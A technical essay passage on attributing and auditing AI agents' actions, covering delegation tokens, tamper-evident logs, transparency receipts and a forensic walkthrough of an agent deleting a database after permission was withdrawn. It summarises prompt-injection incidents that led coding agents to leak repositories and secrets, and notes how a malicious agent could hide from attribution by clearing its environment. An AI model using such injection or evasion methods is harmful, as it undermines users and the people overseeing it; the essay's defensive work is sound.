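Ganesan considers how the design would have performed in five security incidents from 2025 and 2026. Some involve MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools) or npm (a registry of JavaScript packages).

| Incident | What happened | Expected outcome | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP prompt injection | A malicious issue led an agent to copy private repositories into a public pull request | Contained | The mandate covers only named repositories |
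| Comment and Control | A crafted pull-request title made several coding agents leak secrets | Blocked | The agent's environment contains no secrets |
| Coding-agent exploits | Crafted branch names and settings files stole tokens or got around safeguards | Contained | The authenticator enforces the limits from outside the agent |
| Nx "s1ngularity" | Malicious packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines | Blocked | There are no credentials on disk to collect |
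| Shai-Hulud worm | A worm stole publishing tokens and spread through its victims' packages | Blocked | Each publication needs a person's approval, and keys don't work on other machines |

These are Ganesan's qualitative judgements. He has not built the full system or measured any part of it, and his security analysis is informal. He also chose the incidents partly because they illustrate different failures, so they explain the design well but are a weak test of it.

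Most of the outcomes look plausible, but only on the big assumption that every service supports the design. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. A single old token left in a file would give the Nx malware something to steal. The GitHub result depends on a narrow mandate, because one covering both the public and private repositories might have allowed the leak. "Blocked" seems too strong for the worm, since a maintainer could approve an infected release that looked routine.

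Malware on A's machine might also request a signature from the authenticator. The authenticator is supposed to reject requests from any process it didn't launch, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which process made a request. Ganesan concedes that someone with administrator rights could defeat this check.

### Other ways to record the permission

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar kind of delegation almost two years earlier, using three tokens. The first is the ordinary ID token that B gets by logging in, and the second describes the agent. B signs the third, the delegation token, which contains references to the other two (such as their hashes) along with limits and an expiry time. Their framework doesn't require the agent's key to be in hardware. It also needs B to have a signing key, which an ordinary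 login doesn't provide. Ganesan's use of passkeys is a practical way to provide one.

South and colleagues say more about how B would write the limits. B might tell a model, "Let the agent use the projectAlpha folders, but not the financial ones." The model turns this into formal rules, B corrects them, and ordinary software enforces them. South and colleagues recommend basing the limits on resources, such as folders and tables, because software can check these more reliably than a task like "tidy up". They acknowledge that B could miss a subtle mistake in the translation, and that an attacker could manipulate the model into writing rules that allow too much.

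Large companies are more likely to encounter the identity-assertion grant, which *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) specifies. B logs in to the company's identity provider, and the application running the agent receives proof of the login. The application exchanges this proof for a grant addressed to another service's authorisation server, which can then issue an access token. B doesn't see another consent screen, because the company's administrators have already decided which applications may connect.

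The grant is good evidence that the company allowed an application to act for B, but weaker evidence about A. The May 2026 version of the draft makes the `act` claim optional and doesn't define how the identity provider should process an actor token. The grant names the client application, but if twenty agents run inside that application, its name doesn't distinguish them. According to the draft, the client's identity is no substitute for the actor's. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors across token types.

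Key binding is optional too. If A includes a DPoP proof with its request, the identity provider should tie the grant to A's key. The response doesn't indicate whether it did, so Parecki and colleagues advise the client to inspect the grant. Otherwise A could ask for a key-bound grant and receive an unbound one without noticing.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is the broadest of the four. It describes a model called AIMS (Agent Identity Management System), which treats an agent as a running workload and combines existing standards such as SPIFFE and OAuth. AIMS puts the agent's name in the token's `client_id` claim and the person's in `sub`. A token with no `act` claim might therefore still identify the agent, so an investigator needs to know which convention a company follows. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version.

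| Design | Who signs for B's permission | How a service can identify the agent | Hardware keys | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganesan | B, with a passkey | Its key, named in the mandate | Minimum level set in each mandate | Design only |
| South and colleagues | B | Its agent-ID token | Not required | Proposed framework |
| Parecki and colleagues | The identity provider, after B logs in | The client's name, and perhaps an `act` claim | Not required | IETF draft, in use by some identity providers |
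| Kasselman and colleagues | The authorisation server, after B approves | The client's name | Optional | Adopted by an IETF working group |

People working on these standards disagree about how much is missing. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an insider's account of AIMS, argues that the standards already exist and the remaining work is to assemble them. That seems about right for one agent acting for one person. It is less convincing for a chain of sub-agents, where Prasad et al. and McGuinness each identify rules the standards leave undefined.

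A company that only needs to attribute actions internally could reasonably start with its existing identity provider and make sure every token identifies the agent. B's own signature is worth the extra work when someone might accuse the company of inventing B's permission.

### Agents that start on a schedule

B was probably asleep at 02:14. If a timer started A, the company has to decide whether A was acting for B or on its own behalf.

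OAuth lets A authenticate with its own key and get a token that doesn't name a person. Such a token is accurate if A runs under its own standing authority, but it doesn't show who set up the job or what they allowed. The company then needs a separate record of that, such as a signed and dated change to the schedule.

Alternatively, A can keep using permission that B gave earlier. A refresh token lets software obtain new access tokens when the person is no longer present. With the identity-assertion grant, A may be able to exchange a refresh token for a new grant without B logging in again. The identity provider must check that nobody has revoked the refresh token, and it should apply B's current details and the current policy. If administrators closed B's account when B left the company on Friday, a job on Saturday night should fail.

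These tokens have B as their subject even when B is not at a computer. The grant can include an `auth_time` claim, which records when B last logged in. If the company logs that time (17:40, say) alongside the deletion time (02:14), nobody should mistake a standing permission for an instruction that B gave at 02:14.

In Ganesan's design, routine actions can go ahead overnight under a mandate that B signed earlier, but anything on the approval list has to wait for a person. The company could wake an on-call engineer, let the job wait until morning, or permit a narrow set of deletions in advance, such as rows more than a year old in `test_orders`. Allowing every deletion in advance would keep the job running but remove the check that the approval list was meant to provide.

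A nightly cloud job needs a new mandate for each run, because a cloud credential lasts for one task and a mandate names a particular key. B could sign one every evening, or a longer-lived agent could pass a narrower mandate to each run. The second option is more practical, but the longer-lived agent's own mandate should expire every few months so that somebody has to decide whether the job is still needed.

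### Approvals given without reading

Suppose B did receive a prompt at 02:13 and approved the deletion in two seconds. The signature is valid and covers exactly this action. It shows that B's passkey was used to approve the request, but not that B read or understood it.

South and colleagues call this problem "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests start granting them without a proper review. Ganesan says it would take user studies to find out whether people read such prompts carefully. Neither paper measures how often people approve without reading.

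If B reads a random tenth of the prompts, a harmful request has a 90% chance of going unread. The time between showing the prompt and receiving the approval is weak evidence of whether B read it. Two seconds is too short to read a long SQL statement, but a two-minute delay might only mean that B was doing something else.

Reducing the number of prompts probably helps more than adding detail to them. South and colleagues recommend fixed rules for common cases and prompts only for rare or sensitive ones. Ganesan's mandate is similar, since B lists in advance the actions that need approval.

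The approval prompt also has to describe the action correctly. A passkey device signs a hash that B can't read, so B relies on other software to show the action it represents. If the model wrote the summary, it could describe the deletion of `orders` as "remove old test data", and B's signature would still be valid. Ordinary code should generate the summary from the fields that B's approval covers, and the company should keep the exact text B saw.

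A click in the agent's own window is much weaker evidence, because whoever controls the harness could have faked it. Kasselman and colleagues say such a click must not count as authorisation on its own. They want the authorisation server to confirm the request with B separately, for example through a notification on B's phone. The server then has its own record of B's answer, which an intruder who controls only A's machine can't rewrite.

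## Keeping records that reveal later changes

When A asks the database to delete `orders`, the request can carry A's signature, a token naming B and a recent quote from `build-12`. This evidence helps an investigator only if some program saved it at 02:14 and nobody has altered the copy since. The investigator has to find out which program wrote the record, what data that program could access, and who could have changed its log afterwards.

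### Who writes the record

There are four obvious candidates, and none of them sees everything:

| Recorder | What it can see | What it can miss or leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A's harness | The prompt, the model's output, tool calls, local file edits, tasks given to helpers | Anything at all, if an intruder controls it; what the database did beyond its reply |
| A gateway between A and the services | Each request that passes through it, the credential and the reply | Requests that take another route; work on A's own machine; the reason for a request |
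| The database | The request as it arrived and the data it changed | What B asked for; earlier agents in the chain, unless the token names them; changes its administrators make directly |
| An independent recorder | Whatever the other three send it | Whatever they never send |

Disputes are usually about A, so the harness is the weakest source for settling them, even though it has the most information. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, accept that an agent can produce useful telemetry about itself, but argue that this alone cannot give a third party non-repudiation. They want tools and services to record each request as it arrived, whatever the agent reported.

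A gateway works well as long as nothing can bypass it. The PocketOS agent called Railway with an ordinary command-line program, so a gateway that handled only the agent's configured tools would have missed the deletion. Ganesan's authenticator is harder to bypass, because services that support the design accept only requests it has signed. It records each request it signs or refuses. A run of refusals just before the deletion would suggest that A was attempting actions it had no permission to take.

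However, the authenticator writes its record before the database acts, so an entry marked "allowed" shows only that A got a signature. The company still needs the database's record to show that the deletion happened. The authenticator also can't observe local actions that need no credential, such as file edits. The harness may report these, and the authenticator labels them as runtime-reported to distinguish them from its own observations.

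An independent recorder is useful because the people who run A can't quietly edit its copy, though it adds no new view of events. Kühlewind and Birkholz allow the agent's own host process to do the recording, which is simpler, but they warn that the agent and the recorder could then collude. They also describe agents sending their records to each other over their existing connection. This gives each party a copy of the other's records without any new infrastructure, though each party still controls its own store.

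For an action as serious as deleting a database, the gateway and the database should probably each write a record, under different administrators. The company can then use the harness's transcript to explain these records.

### Four types of record

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Each of the three companies may have an accurate log of its own part, but the user can't tell whose agent went wrong unless someone can join the logs.

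Their architecture passes a shared trace identifier along with each request, so that records from different organisations can refer to the same task. It has four types of record:

- An interaction record covers what people and agents told each other, such as B's instruction to A or an approval that B refused.
- An action record covers one operation on a system, such as the deletion.
- A delegation record covers a transfer of authority, such as A letting a helper delete rows from `test_orders` until 02:30.
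- An authorisation transition record covers a change in what someone may do, with the state before and after, the cause and the person or agent responsible.

The last type, the transition record, is less common in existing logs. It helps when a token remains valid after the permission behind it has ended. An investigator who replayed these records in order would find that B had withdrawn permission at 02:05, even if the database logged a valid token at 02:14.

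With A's details filled in, the draft's sample action record looks like this:

```
{
  "event_id": "act-812",
  "trace_id": "trace-cleanup-31",
  "parent_id": "int-790",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-13T02:14:07Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "agent-a" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "engineer-b" },
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "orders-db",
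    "operation": "delete_database"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["engineer-b", "agent-a"],
  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["orders.delete"],
    "expires_at": "2026-11-13T02:20:00Z"
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `event_id`, `type` | This record's own name, and which of the four types it is |
| `trace_id` | The task, shared by every record that belongs to it |
| `parent_id` | The record that led to this one, here B's instruction |
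| `timestamp` | The time by the recorder's clock |
| `actor` | Who performed the action |
| `on_behalf_of` | Whose authority the actor used |
| `action` | The kind of call, the system it reached and the operation |
| `delegation_chain` | Everyone who passed the authority on, in order |
| `authorization` | What the permission covered and when it would expire |

The `delegation_chain` field is a plain list of names for tracing. Any cryptographic evidence of the chain stays in the access token, so the company should keep the token too. The `parent_id` field is the most useful addition to an ordinary log because it links the deletion to the words that prompted it.

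The sample has no field for the outcome, so it doesn't show whether the deletion succeeded. It also lacks a digest of the SQL statement and a signature. Kühlewind and Birkholz present the field names as placeholders and leave the real format to later work. They say that an action record may include attestation evidence or a reference to it, and that a recorder can note when no such evidence was available. A company building this today would want to add the outcome, the statement's digest, the serial number of A's certificate and the recorder's signature.

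The draft is also unclear about who writes action records. In its overview, the agent writes them, but in its definition, they are written at the boundary where the action took effect. The second reading is better for attribution, because a compromised harness could then falsify only its own account.

Kühlewind and Birkholz name three problems that the architecture does not solve. The first is a service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary. The second is collusion among the operators of all the roles. In a small company, one team might run the harness, the gateway, the database and the log, so a single dishonest administrator would be enough. The third is the alignment of the model behind the agent. Perfect records could show that A deleted the database because it misread B's instruction, but they would not prevent A from doing it again.

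The work is at an early stage in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). In May 2026, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) requested a "birds of a feather" session, where participants discuss whether a topic deserves a working group. In the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), Thomas Fossati commented that the proposal overlapped a lot with existing groups, including those for OAuth and workload identity. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. The request's history gives no reason, so it is unclear whether the overlap influenced the decision.

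The IETF scheduled a 90-minute session under the same name for its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda excluded presentations of solution drafts and gave the longest slot to debate about the scope and charter of a possible group. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, mentions the session as part of a recurring theme at the meeting, the difficulty of identifying agents. The September version of the architecture is an individual draft, so a company can use its vocabulary but can't assume that other companies' logs will follow it.

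### A hash chain with three entries

Good fields don't stop anyone from editing the record later. A hash chain makes many edits visible by putting a digest of each entry into the next one. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a log format for agents that uses this rule:

$$\text{prev\_hash}(N) = H(\text{record}(N-1))$$

The digest covers the complete previous record, including that record's own `prev_hash` and any signature. Before computing the digest, software writes the record in a standard form, so changes in spacing or field order don't alter the result. The first record in a session has no previous digest.

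The toy function from the measured-boot example (multiply by 7, add, keep the last two digits) can stand in for the hash. A number represents each entry's text.

| Entry | Text | Number for the text | Previous digest stored in the entry | The entry's own digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A starts its session | 31 | none | **31** |
| 2 | A deletes `orders` | 58 | 31 | 7 × 31 + 58 = 275, so **75** |
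| 3 | A reports that it has finished | 24 | 75 | 7 × 75 + 24 = 549, so **49** |

If someone changes entry 2 to "A deletes old rows from `test_orders`", whose number is 63, its digest becomes 7 × 31 + 63 = 280, which reduces to 80. Entry 3 still contains the old digest, 75, so a checker that recomputes the chain finds the mismatch.

A more careful forger would also change the stored digest in entry 3 from 75 to 80. The digest of entry 3 is then 7 × 80 + 24 = 584, which gives 84. No later entry contains the old value of 49, so every link in the forged chain is correct. The same method works with SHA-256, and an ordinary computer can rebuild a chain of a million short entries in seconds.

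Signing every entry prevents forgery by an intruder who can only write to the disk where the log is stored. It doesn't stop the log's owner, who controls the signing key and can use it to sign forged entries even if the key is kept in a TPM.

Dropping the last entries is even easier. If someone removes entries 2 and 3, entry 1 is still a valid chain with a valid signature. In Sharif's format, each session should end with a closing record that contains a digest of the whole session. A missing closing record may mean that entries were removed, but a crash would also leave a session without one. An owner could also delete A's entire session, because each session starts a new chain and the other chains would still pass their checks.

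Someone outside the owner's control can guard against all of this by saving the latest digest. A customer who had written down 49 at 02:16 could detect the change from the forger's 84, and could also detect a log that ended at entry 1.

### Proving that one record is in a large log

Checking a single entry in a hash chain against a saved digest is slow, because the checker also needs every later entry. With a million entries, that is a lot of data to send, and the checker may have no reason to see much of it.

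A Merkle tree solves this problem by hashing records in pairs. Take eight records, numbered 0 to 7, with digests $h_0$ to $h_7$. The log hashes neighbouring digests together to get four new ones, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the last two to get a single value called the root. The right-hand side of the tree, for instance, is built like this:

$$h_{67} = H(h_6, h_7), \qquad h_{4567} = H(h_{45}, h_{67}), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{0123}, h_{4567})$$

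Suppose a checker has the root and a copy of record 7. To prove that the record is in the log, the log's operator sends $h_6$, $h_{45}$ and $h_{0123}$. The checker hashes the record to get $h_7$, works through the three equations above, and compares the result with the root. If anyone had changed record 7, the two would not match. This is an inclusion proof, and the checker never sees the other seven records. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample proof of the same form, with three digests for the last record in a tree of eight.

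The proof needs one digest for each level of the tree. A log of 1,048,576 records has 20 levels, because

$$1{,}048{,}576 = 2^{20}$$

and each SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes long, so the proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. Sending the digests of all the records would take about 34 million bytes. Doubling the size of the log adds only another 32 bytes to the proof.

An inclusion proof concerns one version of the log. A consistency proof shows that a later version contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order, with new records only at the end. Suppose that the log had four records when the checker last looked, with root $h_{0123}$, and now has eight. The operator sends $h_{4567}$, and the checker computes

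$$H(h_{0123},\ h_{4567})$$

and compares it with the new root. If someone had altered or removed one of the first four records, the old root would no longer fit into the new tree. When the sizes are less convenient, the proof needs a few more digests, but it stays about as short as an inclusion proof.

### Outside witnesses and receipts

A dishonest operator can still keep two logs. It could show the company's insurer a tree with the deletion and a customer a tree without it. Both trees would grow properly, so both sets of proofs would pass. This is called equivocation, and the insurer and customer can detect it only by comparing the roots they were given.

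Outside witnesses make that comparison routine. Each witness stores the last root it saw, requests a consistency proof when a new one appears, and signs the new root if the proof passes. A checker who requires signatures from, for example, two of three independent witnesses can rely on an operator's root without contacting every other reader of the log. In Ganesan's design, the services that A uses have a similar role, because each signed request contains the latest digest of the authenticator's chain. This works well if the services belong to different companies, but if A calls only the company's own databases, no witness is independent of the company.

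Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and three co-authors describe a more general arrangement known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), which the IETF published in June 2026 as RFC 9943. A transparency service runs an append-only log for other people's signed statements. To register the record of A's deletion, the company would do roughly the following:

1. The recorder puts the record, or just its hash, into a statement that identifies the recorder and the subject, and signs it.
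2. The transparency service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which it must also publish in the log.
3. The service adds the statement to the log.
4. It returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log contains the statement.

Anyone who has the statement, the receipt and the service's public key can check them offline. The log's owner can no longer delete the record and deny that it existed, because other people may hold the receipt. If the company registered only a hash, though, it must also keep the record, because the log will show that a record existed but not what was in it.

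The service also records the time it added each statement. If a laptop is stolen at 13:50, a signed record that the service registered at 13:40 is still good evidence.

The service can't check whether a record is true, and it may not even be able to read the record, which can be encrypted. A recorder that signs a false account of the deletion gets just as good a receipt as one that signs a true account. Birkholz and colleagues aim only to prevent a dishonest issuer from later hiding or changing what it signed.

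The standard requires every receipt format to support inclusion proofs but makes consistency proofs optional. Without consistency proofs, an auditor has to replay the whole log to check that nobody has rewritten it. A company choosing a service should therefore ask for them, and prefer a service it doesn't run itself. If a single service might be compromised, Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend registering the same statement with several services and keeping all the receipts.

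Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, works on the same principles, so the basic method has long been in use. Applying the method to agents is newer. RFC 9943 gives examples only from software supply chains, and the auditing architecture lists SCITT rules for agent records as future work. Birkholz co-wrote both documents, so the architecture's choice of SCITT is not an independent endorsement.

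Registering records in batches also leaves a short window for forgery. If the recorder registers a batch every ten minutes and the deletion is recorded just after 02:14, someone who controls the recorder has almost six minutes to rewrite that record before the 02:20 batch gives anyone else a digest of it. The company can close most of that window by registering dangerous actions immediately and leaving routine ones for the next batch.

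### Keys that can't sign for the past

If the recorder uses one signing key all night, an intruder who takes over the recorder at 03:30 can easily add a false record dated 02:14, even if the key is in a TPM.

A forward-secure scheme replaces the signing key at regular intervals and destroys the old one. In a simple version, the recorder creates 24 key pairs at midnight, one for each hour, and a separate long-term key signs the list matching each public key to its hour. At 03:00 the recorder destroys the private key for the hour that has just ended. The intruder who arrives at 03:30 can sign records for that hour and later ones, but can't produce a signature that a checker would accept for 02:14. The long-term key must be stored elsewhere, or the intruder could certify a replacement key for the earlier hour. Other schemes compute each key from the previous one with a one-way function, so an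 intruder who obtains the current key can't recover earlier ones.

Deleting a key's file may not destroy the key. A TPM often stores keys outside the chip as encrypted files that only that chip can load, so an intruder with an old copy could load the key again. One solution is to tie each key to a counter inside the TPM that can only go up. The recorder raises the counter at the end of the hour, after which the old key no longer works.

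Ganesan specifies a forward-secure key for the authenticator's records. This protects records from a later intruder, but not from an owner who copied the keys before the recorder destroyed them. The company's customers would need receipts from an outside service to guard against that owner.

### Gaps, and actions that nobody recorded

An intruder who can't forge old records may instead stop the recorder for a while. Ganesan's authenticator therefore produces a signed heartbeat, so that interruptions can be detected. Suppose a recorder sends a heartbeat to an outside log every 30 seconds, and the log receives one at 02:13:30 and the next at 02:16:00. The deletion at 02:14:07 falls inside this gap of two and a half minutes, so an investigator knows to look elsewhere for evidence of what happened.

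Heartbeats are more useful if each one includes the number of records so far and the latest digest. If someone then deletes the last few entries, the log will no longer match a heartbeat that an outsider already holds. The heartbeats need to leave the machine promptly, because an intruder could later use the current key to forge any that are stored only locally.

A gap in the log doesn't show whether an attack, a crash or a network fault caused it. In Sharif's format, an agent that restarts after a crash is supposed to insert a record documenting the gap. This helps with accidental failures, but it relies on the agent's own software to report them.

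Ganesan writes that an administrator who stops the authenticator can't avoid leaving a "provable gap", which seems right. But an administrator who found an old API key for the database could delete `orders` without going through the authenticator. The heartbeats would continue, and the log wouldn't record the deletion.

Better signatures can't reveal actions that were never recorded, because a signature is evidence only about a message that exists. If a log contains 60 signed records of agent A's actions, the signatures show that something with the recorder's key signed those 60 records. They would be just as valid if A had taken 61 actions. Some logs can prove that they don't contain a record of a particular database change, but the change may still have happened.

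Comparing lists that different people keep can reveal missing records. The counter in Ganesan's signed requests helps with this comparison. If the database received signatures numbered 118 to 121 and the recorder's log has only 118, 119 and 121, somebody removed record 120 or never wrote it. The comparison misses any action that both lists leave out.

The company can go further and have the database require a receipt, showing that the request was recorded, before it carries out an operation such as deleting a table. Afterwards, the database would write a second record with the outcome. If there is no receipt, the database can't have deleted the table in response to a request. Every such deletion would have to wait for the transparency service, and an outage would block deletions altogether, so this makes sense only for a short list of dangerous operations. It also wouldn't stop someone with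 direct access to the disks from deleting the database's files.

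## Reconstructing an access path after an incident

An access path is the sequence of identities, credentials and systems through which an action reached its target. An investigator reconstructs it backwards from the damage. Agent A's transcript is a poor starting point, even though it is readable and may contain the command that deleted the `orders` database, because starting there treats A as the suspect from the outset and A's operator can usually edit the transcript.

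Before tracing anything, someone should copy the relevant logs and suspend automatic deletion, or records may expire during the investigation. The work then goes in this order:

| Step | Record needed | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start at the service where the effect occurred | The service's entry, ideally with the request as it arrived | Whether the action happened, when, and what it changed |
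| 2. Find the session and the key | The entry for the login or token that began the session, and the key's identifier | Which of the credential's users acted |
| 3. Find the certificate and the machine | The certificate, the issuer's log and the enrolment record | Whose key it was, and where it was kept |
| 4. Check the attestation in force at the time | The quote, event log and reference values | Whether the machine was running approved software |
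| 5. Replay grants and revocations up to that moment | Every change in permission, with its time | Whether the permission still applied |
| 6. Follow the delegation chain to a person or schedule | The tokens or mandates, or the schedule's history of changes | Who set the task |
| 7. Match the agent's session transcript | The full inputs, outputs and tool calls | Why the agent acted, and whether the model chose the action |

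A missing record doesn't end the investigation, because later steps can still narrow the list of suspects.

### The shared role: fifteen candidates

In this illustrative example, the company uses Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose audit log is CloudTrail. Twelve agents and three engineers could act as `deploy-bot` on the night of the deletion.

On AWS, a program that wants to use a role requests it and receives temporary credentials, which begins a session. The full log entry therefore contains more than the role's name. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, it can include the identifier of the access key, the time AWS issued the credentials and a session name. The session name is weak evidence, because the program requesting the role supplies it. The access key is more useful, since each session has its own. (AWS warns that this field is sometimes empty.)

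The investigator searches for the earlier entry in which AWS issued this key and finds that a program on `build-12` requested it at 01:58. Here the network address identifies the server. For a virtual machine hosted by AWS, the `inScopeOf` field can identify the machine itself. Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "UserIdentity Filtering" Feature in CloudTrail Network Activity Events* reproduces a July 2026 log entry with an example.

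Four of the twelve agents run on `build-12`, and engineer C was logged in there, so five candidates remain. The other ten matter only if one of them had a copy of the credentials. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Credentials Used from GitHub Actions and Non-CI/CD Infrastructure* checks for this kind of theft by flagging any access key used both from GitHub's build machines and from an unexpected network. The investigator runs a similar search and finds that every use of this key came from `build-12`.

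CloudTrail can't narrow the search much further because, as NHIMG's *secretless ai coding shows the limits of copied aws credentials* points out, it doesn't show which process inside a virtual machine used a copied credential. The same is true of a physical server. There is no certificate, and an attestation quote from `build-12` shows that all four agents' harnesses were the approved versions, so it can't distinguish between them. The role's permission was in force, but the only record of B giving A permission is a chat message.

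An AWS feature could have helped with the delegation step, but nobody at the company had set it up. Since AWS (2021) introduced the feature, administrators have been able to require a "source identity" from anyone who takes on a role. The log keeps that identity even if the user moves from one role to another. Red Canary, a security company, demonstrated this by tracing a test call back through two roles to the original user.

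That leaves the transcripts. A's contains a call to delete `orders` at 02:14. Suppose that A's transcript would contain this call with probability 0.95 if A was responsible, and with probability 0.01 if any one of the other four was. If all five were equally likely beforehand, the probability that A did it is now

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 4 \times 0.01} \approx 0.96$$

This is quite strong for a shared role. But if C could edit A's transcript, and had a 50% chance of planting the call after deleting the database by hand, the result is much weaker:

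$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 3 \times 0.01 + 0.5} \approx 0.64$$

The case against A now depends mainly on who could edit one file. Neither figure is evidence that B allowed the deletion.

### The same night with a key for each session

Now suppose that each of A's sessions generates its own key, that A signs whole requests with it, and that A's access token names both A and B. The company also keeps the issuing, attestation and permission records. The investigator finds the following, which is again illustrative:

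| Step | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Service | The database completed the deletion at 02:14:07 and kept the signed request and the token |
| Session and key | The signature passes with a public key that belongs only to session `cleanup-31` |
| Certificate and machine | The central server certified that key for A at 01:58, after a request from `build-12`, whose TPM the company had enrolled |
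| Attestation | Quotes from 02:00 and 02:30 match the approved software, with no restart between them |
| Grants and revocations | B allowed the deletion at 17:40 and withdrew permission at 02:05 |
| Delegation chain | The token, issued at 02:00 and valid until 02:20, names B as the subject and A as the only actor |
| Transcript | A made one call to delete `orders`, and its digest matches the signed request |

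The first three steps reduce fifteen candidates to one without using the transcript, though an intruder with full control of `build-12` could still have used A's key.

Agent A deleted the database nine minutes after B had withdrawn permission, using a token that was still valid. The original claim that A had B's permission was therefore wrong. The company should fix how it revokes tokens instead of blaming B.

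The transcript also helps explain A's decision. B had asked A to delete the old database once its data had moved to a new server, and A had read a status file that listed the move as complete. The move had actually failed, so B withdrew permission. This explanation is less certain than the rest because A's signature covers the request but not what A read beforehand.

Some products now record more of this context. 최 (2026), in *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입*, reports on an AWS service in which agents operate virtual desktops. The service logs the user and the agent as separate identities, captures the screen just before each action, and produces a replay with a summary. An investigator should rely on the screen captures before the summary, because an AI model writes the summary. Customers choose where the files are stored, so they should also restrict who can change them.

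Transcripts can also add suspects. Allam (2026), in *How OIDC workload identity works*, explains that when an agent reads a file of API keys, it sends them to the model provider and leaves them in the session's transcript. Anyone who could read that transcript could then have used the keys.

### What AWS logs about the person behind a role

Without extra configuration, AWS logs often name only a piece of infrastructure. *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?* (Ellin, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to list the company's storage buckets. CloudTrail records the request under a name like `agentcore-bot`. Even if the user presented a valid token to the gateway in front of the agent's tools, the gateway drops the token after checking it, and the tool runs under its own role. AWS acknowledges the problem in its own example, where finding the user behind a role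 called `BusinessAnalytics` takes additional work.

AWS's remedy is trusted identity propagation, which carries the user's identity along with the role. AWS describes an earlier form of it for a command-line program, which works roughly like this:

1. The user signs in with the company's identity provider, and the program receives a signed token.
2. The program uses the token to start a role session.
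3. It exchanges the token for one from IAM Identity Center, AWS's service for managing staff identities.
4. It uses the new token to start another role session, which carries the user's identifier.

CloudTrail then records the role as usual and puts the user's identifier in the `onBehalfOf` field. AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* explains that some services ignore the user when deciding whether to allow a request, so `onBehalfOf` may identify someone whose own rights AWS never checked.

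AWS (2024) announced that every service using version 1.09 or later of the log format records the user. But according to the documentation, not all services log `onBehalfOf`, so a request without the field may still have been made on a user's behalf. Even when the field is present, it identifies B but not the agent B was using.

In a post for the identity company Teleport, Ellin proposes a different fix for the gateway, in which a small program copies the user's name from the token into the arguments of the tool call. According to Ellin, CloudTrail then records the user. But the code shown passes the name only to the tool, so AWS would presumably still log the tool's role unless the tool also started a session in the user's name.

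### Steele's demonstration: naming the agent in CloudTrail

In late 2026, AWS launched an enhanced version of trusted identity propagation that can copy further claims from a company's own identity provider into CloudTrail. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, used it to distinguish an engineer's actions on AWS from those of an agent running on the engineer's laptop. Aidan Steele's demonstration, published on 1 December, works as follows:

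1. A command on the Mac needs AWS credentials, so it calls Steele's credential program.
2. The program checks its environment variables, which are named values that programs pass to other programs they start. Several coding agents put a session identifier there. Claude Code, for instance, sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`.
3. The program connects to Steele's identity provider using a private key in the Mac's Secure Enclave. Only his signed program can use that key.
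4. The identity provider issues a signed token that names the user, the agent, the agent's session and the device.
5. AWS accepts the token, issues temporary credentials and writes the token's claims into the log.

Apple's App Attest, which became available on Macs with macOS 27 in 2026, lets a server verify that a request came from an unaltered copy of an app. Steele considers this the missing piece, because otherwise an agent could replace the credential program with one that gave a false answer.

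He publishes the log entry for a harmless test call, which simply asks AWS to identify the caller. Its most relevant fields are these:

| Field | Value in the example | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| `sessionIssuer` | The role `agent-creds-demo` | Shows whose permissions AWS applied |
| `onBehalfOf` | The user `aidan` | Identifies the person |
| `agent` | `amp`, a coding agent | Identifies the agent program |
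| `agent_session` | A thread identifier | Leads to the right transcript |
| `device_serial` | The Mac's serial number | Identifies the machine |
| `agent_evidence` | `env` | Shows that the agent's identity came from environment variables |

The `agent_session` field could save an investigator a lot of work. An engineer who finds a storage bucket missing can go straight from the log entry to the conversation in which an agent deleted it.

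These fields come from the same signed token, but they aren't equally reliable. The signature shows that the identity provider issued the claims, and App Attest can show that an unaltered program reported them. But that program detects the agent by reading environment variables that other software has set. Steele calls this detection "best-effort" and notes that a malicious agent could start a command with a clean environment and detach it from its parent process. CloudTrail would then record the engineer but not the agent.

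An engineer could also cause the opposite mistake by setting `AMP_THREAD_ID` by hand before deleting a bucket, and the signed entry would attribute the deletion to Amp. An entry that names an agent is therefore a good lead if everyone is honest, but an entry without one is weak evidence that a person acted. Including `agent_evidence` was sensible because it lets the reader see how the program identified the agent.

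Steele says the design is meant more for improving operations than for restricting access. He also suggests using the fields in access rules, for instance to let an engineer read certain files but not the engineer's agent. With this detection method, such a rule would stop only agents that don't try to hide.

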